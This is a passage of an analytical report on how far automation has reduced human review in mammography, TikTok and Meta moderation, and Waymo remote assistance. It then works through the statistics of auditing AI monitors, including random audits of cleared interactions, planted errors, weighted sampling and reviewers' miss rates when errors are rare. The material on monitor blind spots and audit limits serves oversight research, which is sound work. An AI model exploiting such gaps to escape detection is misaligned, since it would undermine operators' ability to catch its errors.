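The Social Security Administration had this difficulty with a simpler tool. Its software transcribed recorded calls, and staff searched the transcripts for problems such as insults or workers who didn't respond to the caller. Staff referred 21,304 calls to regional managers between March 2020 and September 2022. The monthly number varied partly because the staff who ran the searches had other work and didn't always have time.

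In the worst case, 125 days passed between a worker's first identified bad call and the first referral to a regional manager, and the worker had 3,398 more bad calls in that time. Managers first stepped in six days after the referral. Reviewers identified about 80 more bad calls after that, but none after the managers' latest intervention. With another worker, managers took 490 days to act on the first referral, and reviewers identified 59 more bad calls in the meantime. The auditors recommended deadlines for acting on referrals. The agency disagreed, arguing that the time needed depends on the evidence and circumstances of each case.

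## How much has automation cut human review in medicine, content moderation and driverless cars?

In a Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. TikTok has reduced its moderators for the EU by 41% since October 2024, and in early 2026 Waymo had one remote assistant on duty for about every 43 cars. These figures can't be meaningfully averaged, because each measures a different kind of work and the errors at stake range from deleted comments to missed tumours.

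### Breast screening

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) to reduce the chance of missing a cancer. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

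The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so the trial can't separate the effect of this help from the effect of sorting the mammograms.

The table combines the final results with figures on readings and detected cancers from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

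| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per 1,000 women | 2,000 | about 1,120 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so this rule could have saved at most 50% of readings. A saving of 44% implies that about 12% of mammograms had two readers. Radiologists' hours may have fallen by less than 44%, since a radiologist who reads alone may take longer over each image.

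The cancers that appeared later are called interval cancers. Doctors diagnose them between two screenings, or within two years of the last one, after the screening found nothing. The trial found 12% fewer of them with AI, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result when it presents the trial as showing that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%. Gommers and colleagues had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did so.

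Even the top of that range would be a modest loss. For every 1,000 women, there would be about 0.3 extra interval cancers and 880 fewer readings, or one extra cancer for roughly every 2,800 readings saved. Whether that would be acceptable depends on what radiologists do with the time they save. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying they could turn to other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waiting times.

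The rise in the share of cancers found is harder to interpret. Compared with the other group, the AI-supported group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The expert panel thinks a benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

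The added work was small. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists called back 2.2% of the AI-supported group for further tests, compared with 2.0% of the other group. For every 1,000 women screened, that meant two more callbacks and about one more cancer found. AI can also add work by design. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists. Any mammogram the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

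Removing the last human reader from the low-scoring mammograms would save far more labour, but the programme would miss many more cancers. In the study of different software versions, 12.9% of the cancers that screening had found scored below 10 on the version used in MASAI, so they would have been missed if nobody had read those mammograms. The newer version reduced that share to 6.5%, but it did no better on interval cancers. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of them.

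### Content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular figures on their moderation. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises TikTok's report for the first half of 2026. TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024, although it added 64 in the latest half-year. TikTok removed about 104 million items, 94.1% of them without human review.

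The automated share of removals can make human review look smaller than it is. People were involved in the remaining 5.9% of removals, or about 6.1 million items. Divided among 3,738 moderators, that is roughly 13 removals per person per working day. Moderators must therefore spend most of their time on work that a count of removals leaves out, such as reviewing content that turns out to be allowed, handling appeals, and giving feedback to the software.

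The fall in staff also does not measure how much work the software took over. TikTok was already moderating automatically by default in 2024, according to Euronews (2024). Since then, the software may have improved, the company may have accepted less thorough review, or both.

In October 2024, TikTok reported 99.1% accuracy for automated moderation of videos and ads. For the second half of 2025, Social Media Today gives 97.6% for all automated enforcement. The stated error rate rose from 0.9% to 2.4%, but the two figures cover different material. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the later report was the first to include comments, which may be harder to judge than videos.

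At that later rate, about 2.5 million of the roughly 105 million automated decisions in the half-year were wrong. To find them all, people would have to check every decision. Assuming, for illustration, that each check took 30 seconds, this would need about 950 full-time staff, equal to a quarter of TikTok's current EU moderators. TikTok instead leaves much of the work of finding mistakes to users whose posts were removed.

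Meta's mistaken removals are a small share of all content but a much larger share of removals. According to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. It removed less than 1% of content in total, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Across the two platforms, Meta wrongly acted on at least 52.7 million items in three months, or over 570,000 a day.

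Weekly mistakes had still fallen by more than 90% since January 2025, when Meta adopted looser rules. A platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its software doesn't improve, but it may leave more harmful material up. Adult nudity and sexual activity became more common on Meta's platforms over the period.

Meta has since cut its moderators too, to about 5,900 for the EU by August 2026, down 23% from 7,700 in March, according to Drecksler (2026). daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* describes Meta's plan to rely less on outside contractors and more on AI, while experts keep overseeing high-risk decisions such as appeals over disabled accounts. In Meta's early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams and made over 60% fewer errors.

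It is too early to tell whether that holds up in ordinary use. User reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and reports of child sexual exploitation rose by about 22%. On Facebook, reports in every major category fell by at least 10%. Reports can rise because there is more harmful content, the software catches less of it, or users find it easier to complain.

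#### Decisions reversed on appeal

Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to European Commission figures cited in Stieffatre's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. If a person spent one minute on each appeal, which is also an invented figure, the work would occupy about 750 people full time. The 30% reversal rate is compatible with TikTok's 2.4% error rate, because people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong.

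Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025 these bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, also hears complaints about content platforms have left up. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave reported hate speech up, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The figure was 83% for TikTok and 58% for YouTube.

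These cases are a small, unrepresentative selection, so the rates can't be applied to moderation as a whole. But they concern harmful posts that were left up, which TikTok's 97.6% excludes because it is a precision figure and covers only decisions to act.

### Driverless cars

Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several US cities. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any moment. The company employs more in total because they work in shifts around the clock. On that date it had 3,000 cars, which each week drove over four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides.

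Seventy assistants on duty at all times work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. Assuming the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, human drivers would have spent about 267,000 hours a week at the wheel, and the assistants' time is about 4% of that. These figures leave out the mechanics, cleaners and depot workers who keep the fleet running, and Waymo describes the assistants as a fairly small part of its support staff.

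By late November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). With the same 70 assistants, there would be 64 cars per assistant. Waymo says its cars ask for help less often per mile than they used to, so it wouldn't need to add assistants as fast as it adds cars.

#### What the assistants control

Waymo described the work of its remote assistants in a 2026 reply to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote staff. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously or steer them. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, and any free assistant with the right training can answer, usually within seconds. The question may be whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty, or how to get around an obstacle. The car can reject the advice, and in most cases it resolves the question before the answer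 arrives.

About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. That team can also move a stopped car off a fast road at two miles an hour, but as of February it had done so only in training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, allowing them to drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

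None of the seven companies that Markey questioned would say how often its staff intervene. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the 70 assistants are busy all day or mostly waiting.

Human assistance can also introduce errors. The senator's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

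#### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a surge in these requests created a backlog.

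More than 1,500 of the cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo was also slow to answer the emergency services, once taking almost an hour. The city's firefighters and police therefore had to do some of the work that Waymo had automated.

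Seventy assistants may be enough when cars get stuck one at a time, but if 1,500 cars each need one minute of help at once, the last waits 21 minutes, even if all 70 assistants are free at the start. Cars can also block each other, as Stanford CIS points out, so answering requests one by one may not clear a jam.

Waymo responded mainly by changing the software, which now receives information about power cuts and can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Removing them saves labour, but the car must then make the correct decision without human confirmation. Zoox, a competitor, says in its own reply to the senator that it takes cars out of service when its remote staff are too busy.

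#### Mistakes that produce no request

Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Even so, California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without injuries. The published accounts don't say whether the cars requested help, but an assistant who only answers requests can't correct a car that makes a mistake without sending one. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and went back to testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it again needs one person per car there.

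### Why the savings differ

| | Breast screening | Content moderation | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role left to people | At least one reads every mammogram | They review a small share of removals, plus appeals and other cases | They answer when a car asks |
| How common the problem is | 7 to 8 cancers per 1,000 women | Meta removes under 1% of content | About 4 closed-lane incidents per million rides |
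| Usual cost of a mistake | A cancer treated late, or needless tests | A lost post, or harmful content left up | A blocked road, or a crash |
| When the truth emerges | Up to two years later | When someone complains, if anyone does | Often at once |

The driving figure is a rough estimate that assumes half a million rides a week, and many of those never went near a freeway.

Radiologists still read every mammogram, while TikTok removes most offending posts automatically. The harm a mistake can do explains much more of this difference than base rates do, since cancer is about as common in a screening programme as removals are on Meta's platforms. A platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a patient can die because of a late diagnosis. Moderation mistakes can also be serious, which is why Meta keeps people on its riskiest decisions.

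Software needs to be right far more often when it acts on its own flags than when each flag leads to another check. In MASAI's earlier analysis, only about 28% of the women called back in the AI-supported group had cancer. That precision is acceptable because further tests clear the others before anyone treats them. If a platform removed posts with the same precision, most of its removals would be wrong.

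In driving, the low base rate matters because a person watching for closed-lane mistakes would see one in about 260,000 rides, so constant watching would take a great deal of labour for each mistake found. Waymo can do without it for most problems because a car often detects that it is stuck and can usually stop safely while it waits for help. An AI agent that asks its user for help after several blocked attempts works in much the same way. This doesn't protect against mistakes the agent doesn't detect.

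How quickly an operator can find out that it has cut too much human review depends on how soon errors come to light. Construction workers and police officers see a driverless car enter a closed lane, and California acted within a week of the incident on 5 November. A content platform learns about many wrongful removals from appeals, but gets less feedback on harmful posts that nobody reports.

Breast screening has the slowest feedback. The last women joined the MASAI trial in December 2022, and its results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. By then there was a newer version of the software, which the trial hadn't tested. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's record has the same problem, because the company keeps changing its cars and software while it accumulates miles.

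## How many unflagged interactions must people audit?

An operator can find out what its monitor misses before harm comes to light by having people audit a random sample of the interactions the monitor cleared. The rarer the errors are, the more interactions people must read. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cleared interactions contain an error, they must read about 30,000 and find no errors. At 30 minutes each, a plausible time for reading the record of a long agent task, that takes 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person.

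### Why flags cannot show what a monitor misses

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that reviewing only flagged interactions can't put any useful limit on the number of missed errors. Suppose two services have identical flags, but everything the monitor cleared is harmless at one and harmful at the other. Reviewers who read only flags see the same cases at both services, so anything they calculate from those cases will be the same for both. They can't rule out the worse service, however many flags they read or how carefully.

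At the example service, the two automated checks send 29 cases a day to human reviewers, who confirm eight or nine harmful interactions. Recall is about 86% if the checks miss one or two others and 8% if they miss 100, but the reviewers see the same 29 cases either way.

Lawyers have the same difficulty when software selects the documents that may matter in a lawsuit, and they check a sample of the ones it left out. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field developed "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, enough to estimate the share of relevant documents among the unread ones to within two percentage points. If only 1% of a collection is relevant, that margin is bigger than the share the lawyers want to measure. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of about this size may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

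### The sample size when people find no errors

Suppose that a share p of the cleared interactions contain an error, and that people read n of them at random. Each one is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean audit supports the claim that the error rate is below p, with 95% confidence, if a rate of p or more would produce a clean audit at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

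n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is roughly 3 ÷ p. This is the "rule of three", and it also means that after n clean reviews, the error rate is probably below 3 ÷ n.

| Claim about cleared interactions | Clean reviews needed | Hours at 6 minutes each | Hours at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 contain an error | 299 | 30 | 150 |
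| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | about 3 million | 300,000 | 1.5 million |

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is, because 3 ÷ n is an upper limit, not an estimate. A small audit likewise gives a high limit even if the monitor is excellent.

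Operators can also choose a different confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small medical trials. At 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, which reduces the number of reviews by about a quarter. At 99% it becomes 4.6.

A good monitor can easily fail such an audit. If the true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit the operator wants to prove, a sample of 30,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. If reviewers find one error, the operator needs a sample of about 47,000 to support the same claim. The operator must also choose the sample size and the rule for passing in advance, because it cannot claim 95% confidence if it keeps extending the audit until the result looks good.

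The formula also assumes that people recognise every error they read. If they recognise only 80%, the sample has to be 25% larger.

### What a random audit can show at the example service

The example service misses about 1.5 harmful interactions a day among the nearly one million that it clears. People would have to read roughly 690,000 cleared interactions to expect to find one harmful one, which would take 69,000 hours at six minutes each. If they audited 200 a day, as the earlier staffing calculation assumed, they would need more than nine years to read that many.

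At a service with 10 harmful interactions a day, reviewing 30,000 unflagged interactions and finding none harmful would show only that the monitor misses no more than about 100 a day. Even if the monitor caught nothing, an audit of that size would find no harmful interactions 74% of the time.

To learn about recall, the operator has to compare the number of harmful interactions its checks miss with the number they catch. Reviewers confirm an average of 8.55 harmful interactions a day, so recall is above 50% if the checks miss fewer than 8.55 a day. To show this, reviewers would have to audit about 350,000 unflagged interactions and find none harmful.

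Reading the interactions in a cleverer order can't remove most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on the number of reviews for any audit that must be valid wherever the missed errors lie, even one that chooses each case based on what earlier ones contained. To rule out 10 or more missed errors on a single day at the example service, a simple random audit needs about 259,000 clean reviews. By their formula, any method that succeeds at least half the time when there are no missed errors must read at least 45,000 interactions on average.

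The operator also can't use the same audit sample to improve its monitor and to prove that the improved version works. If engineers adjust the monitor to catch the errors that people found, it will do well on that sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require fresh labels for each round. An operator that changes its monitor every month and wants to prove the 1-in-10,000 limit each time would need 30,000 new reviews a month.

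Operators can audit fewer unflagged interactions if they know something about where the errors are or what they look like, but the reduction depends on how good that knowledge is.

### Sampling risky groups more heavily

The second check at the example service discards about 980 flags a day. These discarded flags contain 0.45 of the 1.45 missed errors, so almost a third of the missed errors are in 0.1% of the service's traffic.

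Auditors can read more cases from a risky group if they correct for this afterwards. Each error they find has to count for all the interactions it represents:

estimated missed errors = sum over all groups of (errors found × group size ÷ number reviewed)

The table shows an audit of 20,000 interactions over 100 days, split equally between the two groups.

| Group | Interactions | Missed errors | Reviews | Errors found, on average | What each one counts for |
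|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded by the second check | 98,000 | 45 | 10,000 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Never flagged | 99.9 million | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 9,990 |

A purely random sample of the same size would find 0.03 errors on average. The weighted audit finds four or five, enough for a rough idea of how many real errors the second check discards. But 99 times out of 100, auditors would find none of the never-flagged errors, and their estimate would be about 45 instead of the correct 145. The other time, they would find one, and their estimate would be around 10,000. The method is right on average over many audits, but an operator that runs only one can't rely on that average.

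A detailed risk score helps because auditors can then also concentrate on the more suspicious of the unflagged cases. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to:

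views × (risk score + a small constant)

Pinterest then gives each selected item a weight that cancels out its higher or lower chance of selection. The constant ensures that even items with very low scores are sometimes selected. Without it, the sample might almost never include violations wrongly scored as safe, which auditors most need to find. Over a year of daily use, samples in three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

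Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate worse. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample much more on high-risk items, made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. As in the table, this happens because an unexpected violation among low-risk items gets a very large weight.

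The gains also depend on how well the score predicts errors. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), Amazon researchers Marsigli and Lopez de Haro divided cases into groups and favoured high-risk cases within each group. On a company data set with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 3,200 random ones. On five public data sets, the combined method was 1.4 to 9 times as efficient as random sampling. On the breast cancer data set, one of the five, using the score without the groups was no better than random sampling.

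Grouping cases before sampling can also make recall estimates more precise. In a simulation from the Reserve Bank of Australia's *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 cases from each of ten groups reduced the spread of a recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

The errors in these studies were far more common than those at the example service. Even if weighted sampling were ten times as efficient there, auditors would need 69,000 reviews to expect to find one missed error, which would take nearly a year at 200 a day.

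### Planting known errors

Instead of searching for rare errors, an operator can make its own, feed them to the monitor and count how many it catches:

recall ≈ planted errors caught ÷ errors planted

If the monitor catches 855 of 1,000 planted errors, its recall on errors of this kind is 85.5%, give or take about two percentage points. If a monitor catches every one of 300 planted errors, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such errors, by the rule of three.

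Nobody has to review the results, because the operator already knows which cases are planted errors. People do have to make those errors realistic. If each took 15 minutes (an invented figure), 1,000 planted errors would take 250 hours, compared with 69,000 hours to find a single real error by random audit.

But the result applies to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's version of this calculation requires the known errors to be a random sample of all the real ones. That excludes errors the monitor caught, since it would score 100% on them, and errors someone invented, since they include only the kinds that person thought of.

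Suppose the planted errors represent 80% of the real ones at the example service, and the monitor catches 95% of these. The other 20% are of a kind nobody foresaw, and the monitor catches just under half of them. The test measures a recall of 95%, but the true figure is 85.5%. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, described earlier, the automated check similarly missed real cases about three times as often as artificial ones.

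Operators can widen the test by rewording known errors or adding spelling mistakes. This shows whether small changes let an error go undetected, but any guarantee covers only the kinds of change the testers specified beforehand.

Planted errors are much better than random audits at showing that a monitor has deteriorated. If an update cuts recall on the same 1,000 planted errors from 95% to 90%, the operator can see the drop the same day. At the example service, a random audit of 200 interactions a day could run for years without revealing such a change.

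### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

An AI model can label far more interactions than people can. If people label a small random sample of the same traffic, the operator can measure the model's mistakes and correct for them. Statisticians call one such method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

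corrected rate = AI's rate on the large sample − (AI's rate − people's rate, both on the small sample)

Suppose an operator wants to know how often its chatbot gives wrong answers. An AI model labels 100,000 answers and marks 6% as wrong. People label 1,000 answers and mark 45 as wrong, while the AI marks 60 of the same 1,000 as wrong. The AI's rate on this sample is 1.5 percentage points too high, so subtracting 1.5 points from the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%.

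Using the AI's labels as well makes the estimate more precise. If the AI wrongly marked 20 of the 1,000 answers and missed 5, the margin of error is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.3 for the human labels alone. People would need to label about 1,700 answers to get the same margin without the AI.

The method assumes that people label cases correctly and sample them at random from the same traffic. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions also assume that the choice of cases doesn't depend on earlier labels, though some newer ones allow it to.

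A related correction uses the labelling model's recall and false-alarm rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two quantities to estimate how often an AI model fails, again from a small set of human labels and a much larger set of automated ones.

Both corrections work poorly when errors are rare. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of content breaks a rule, and the labelling model has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%. The model would label 0.19% of content as rule-breaking, which the formula corrects to 0.1%. But if the false-alarm rate were actually 0.12%, the true rate of rule-breaking would be 0.08%, so a mistake of 0.02 percentage points in one input changes the answer by about a fifth.

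At the example service, a labelling model with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mark about 1,000 cleared interactions a day as harmful, when at most one or two of them are. To correct for this, the operator would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about one in a million, which would take more human labels than it was trying to save. A refinement of prediction-powered inference gives the automated labels less weight when they help little, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on human labels.

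Policy violations on Pinterest are evidently common enough for automated labels to be useful. Pinterest's model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of three typical policy areas, at about 5% of the cost of human labels. People check a random part of each day's sample. Before using a new measure, Pinterest compares the model's results with the majority view of three human reviewers. False alarms push the measured rate up, so the company at first treats any sudden rise as suspect. The model relabels the same items, and specialists examine the ones that affect the result most.

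### When too little auditing adds to the workload

Audits take reviewers' time, but they can also save time by showing which decisions people can safely leave to software. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, measured both effects in fraud detection. A model gives each payment a fraud score. Software approves low-scoring payments and blocks high-scoring ones, and analysts decide the rest.

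In Deng's scheme, software may approve payments automatically only if audits show that fraud among them is below a set limit. Auditors check a random share of all payments. Each period, the scheme raises the threshold for automatic approval as far as the audit evidence allows and sends the remaining payments to analysts.

The table shows results for 334,125 online payments over 112 days, with a fraud limit of 2% and audit results that arrived three days late. Deng reports the audit rates and totals. The two middle columns follow from these figures, because auditors check the same share of the automatically approved payments.

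| Audit rate | Payments left to analysts | Audits of automatic approvals | Total human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

With a 5% audit rate, the scheme had too little evidence to approve many payments that were probably safe. Doubling the rate added 4.7 percentage points of audits but reduced analysts' work by 8.5 points. Above 10%, extra audits took more time than they saved. The best rate varied between data sets. For card payments and for cryptocurrency transactions, it was 20% when audit results arrived immediately.

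#### One day's decision record

The scheme records why it allowed or refused automation. On the first day of the test, it had 6,643 completed audits of payments with scores up to 0.0373. On average they were about 15 days old, and 85 of them, or 1.28%, had turned out to be fraud. The scheme calculated an upper limit of 1.906% for the true fraud rate. This was just below 2%, so it allowed automatic approval of payments with scores up to 0.0373.

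For a single threshold on a single day, the usual 95% limit would be about 1.5%. Deng's limit is stricter because the scheme tests up to 40 thresholds for approval and 40 for blocking every day, and testing more claims makes it more likely that one passes by luck.

Of the day's 3,267 payments, software approved 2,777 and analysts decided 490. The evidence didn't support automatic blocking, so there was none. Auditors also checked 308 of the approved payments, bringing total reviews to 798, or 24.4% of the day's payments. The full data later showed that 41 of the approved payments, or 1.48%, were fraudulent, a figure a manager could not have known on the day.

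#### Late results and old evidence

Audit results often arrive late because a customer may take weeks to dispute a payment. Reviewers therefore spend time on an audit before its evidence can help. On the cryptocurrency data, with a 20% audit rate, the scheme could automate 75.3% of transactions when results were immediate, but only 42.4% when they arrived seven periods late.

Old evidence is also less reliable, since fraud may have increased in the meantime. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about today's risk unless someone assumes a limit on how fast it can change. The scheme therefore requires:

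upper limit from the audits + (assumed change per day × average age of the audits) ≤ allowed fraud rate

In the decision record, the calculated limit was only 0.094 percentage points below the allowed 2%. Because the evidence was 15 days old, the scheme could have stayed within 2% only if fraud was rising by no more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

The amount of human review depends heavily on how fast the fraud rate is assumed to rise. With no allowance for change, the scheme automated 84.4% of the online payments. Allowing for a rise of 0.02 percentage points a day cut that share to 53.0%, and allowing for 0.05 points cut it to 5.4%. At 0.1 points, people had to review every payment.

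If the allowance is too small, the scheme can wrongly authorise automation far more often. In one simulation, it did so in at most about 4% of trials when the allowance was correct, but in up to 61% when the allowance was half as large as it should have been. Managers have to choose the allowance themselves, and Deng found that the development data, the earlier records kept for setting up the scheme, were too sparse to provide a useful figure.

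#### How far the fraud results apply

The study used public data sets that contained no real audits or analysts' decisions, so Deng simulated the random audits and the delays. Its totals count reviews, not hours, and don't show whether a company would save money. The scheme limits the number of fraudulent payments but not their value. Among the automatically approved card payments, the share of money lost to fraud was about three times the share of payments that were fraudulent.

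In a further test on artificial bank account applications, Deng had expected the scheme to return all cases to people at the highest assumed rate of change, but it continued to automate 99% of them. The evidence there still left a margin below the limit, so the same rate of change doesn't require the same response in every setting.

The U-shaped relationship between auditing and total work depends on people deciding whatever the software isn't allowed to. Analysts can do that for a few thousand payments a day, but no staff could read a million AI interactions. An AI company that audits too little will usually leave its monitor running anyway, so its review hours stay low and nobody discovers the errors the monitor missed.

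The limits are also much easier to prove in fraud detection. For a single statistical claim at 95% confidence with no allowance for change, 149 clean audits are enough to show that fraud is below 2%. At the example service, it would take about 1.5 million clean audits to show that fewer than two in a million cleared interactions are harmful.

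## How well do people review when errors are rare?

Most of the calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every harmful interaction they open. In practice they miss some, and experiments suggest they miss a larger share when there are few to find. An hour of review can therefore prevent much less harm at a service where harmful interactions are rare than at one where they are common.

### Rare targets in visual search

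In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target in a series of images. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have replicated this result many times. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

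Professionals also miss more when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those seven were not especially hard to see. The second reading was a laboratory exercise with no patients at stake, which if anything should have made the radiologists less careful.

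Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not clearly change. Small studies tended to find a larger shift in the evidence people needed, so the average may be too high. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI systems seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much these reviewers miss.

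Rarity can have the opposite effect when people sort cases into categories, which is closer to judging whether a chat broke a rule. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people who got no feedback broadened their definition of a category as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a serious violation might start to confirm mild ones.

If Wolfe's miss rates applied to the example service, the second automated check would help reviewers catch more harmful interactions, even though it discards some. With only the first monitor, reviewers see 9 harmful interactions a day among 1,009 flags. If they missed 30%, they would catch 6.3. After the second check, they see 8.55 among about 29 cases. With about 30% of cases real, the miss rate should be between 7% and 16%, so they would catch 7.2 to 8.0. The break-even rule for reviews includes the chance that a reviewer stops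 the harm, and that chance probably falls as precision falls.

The problem is worst in audits of unflagged interactions, where errors are even rarer. If auditors recognised only 27% of the errors they read, as in the baggage game, they would need about 111,000 reviews that found no errors, instead of 30,000, to support the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged interactions contain an error.

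### Deferring to an AI system

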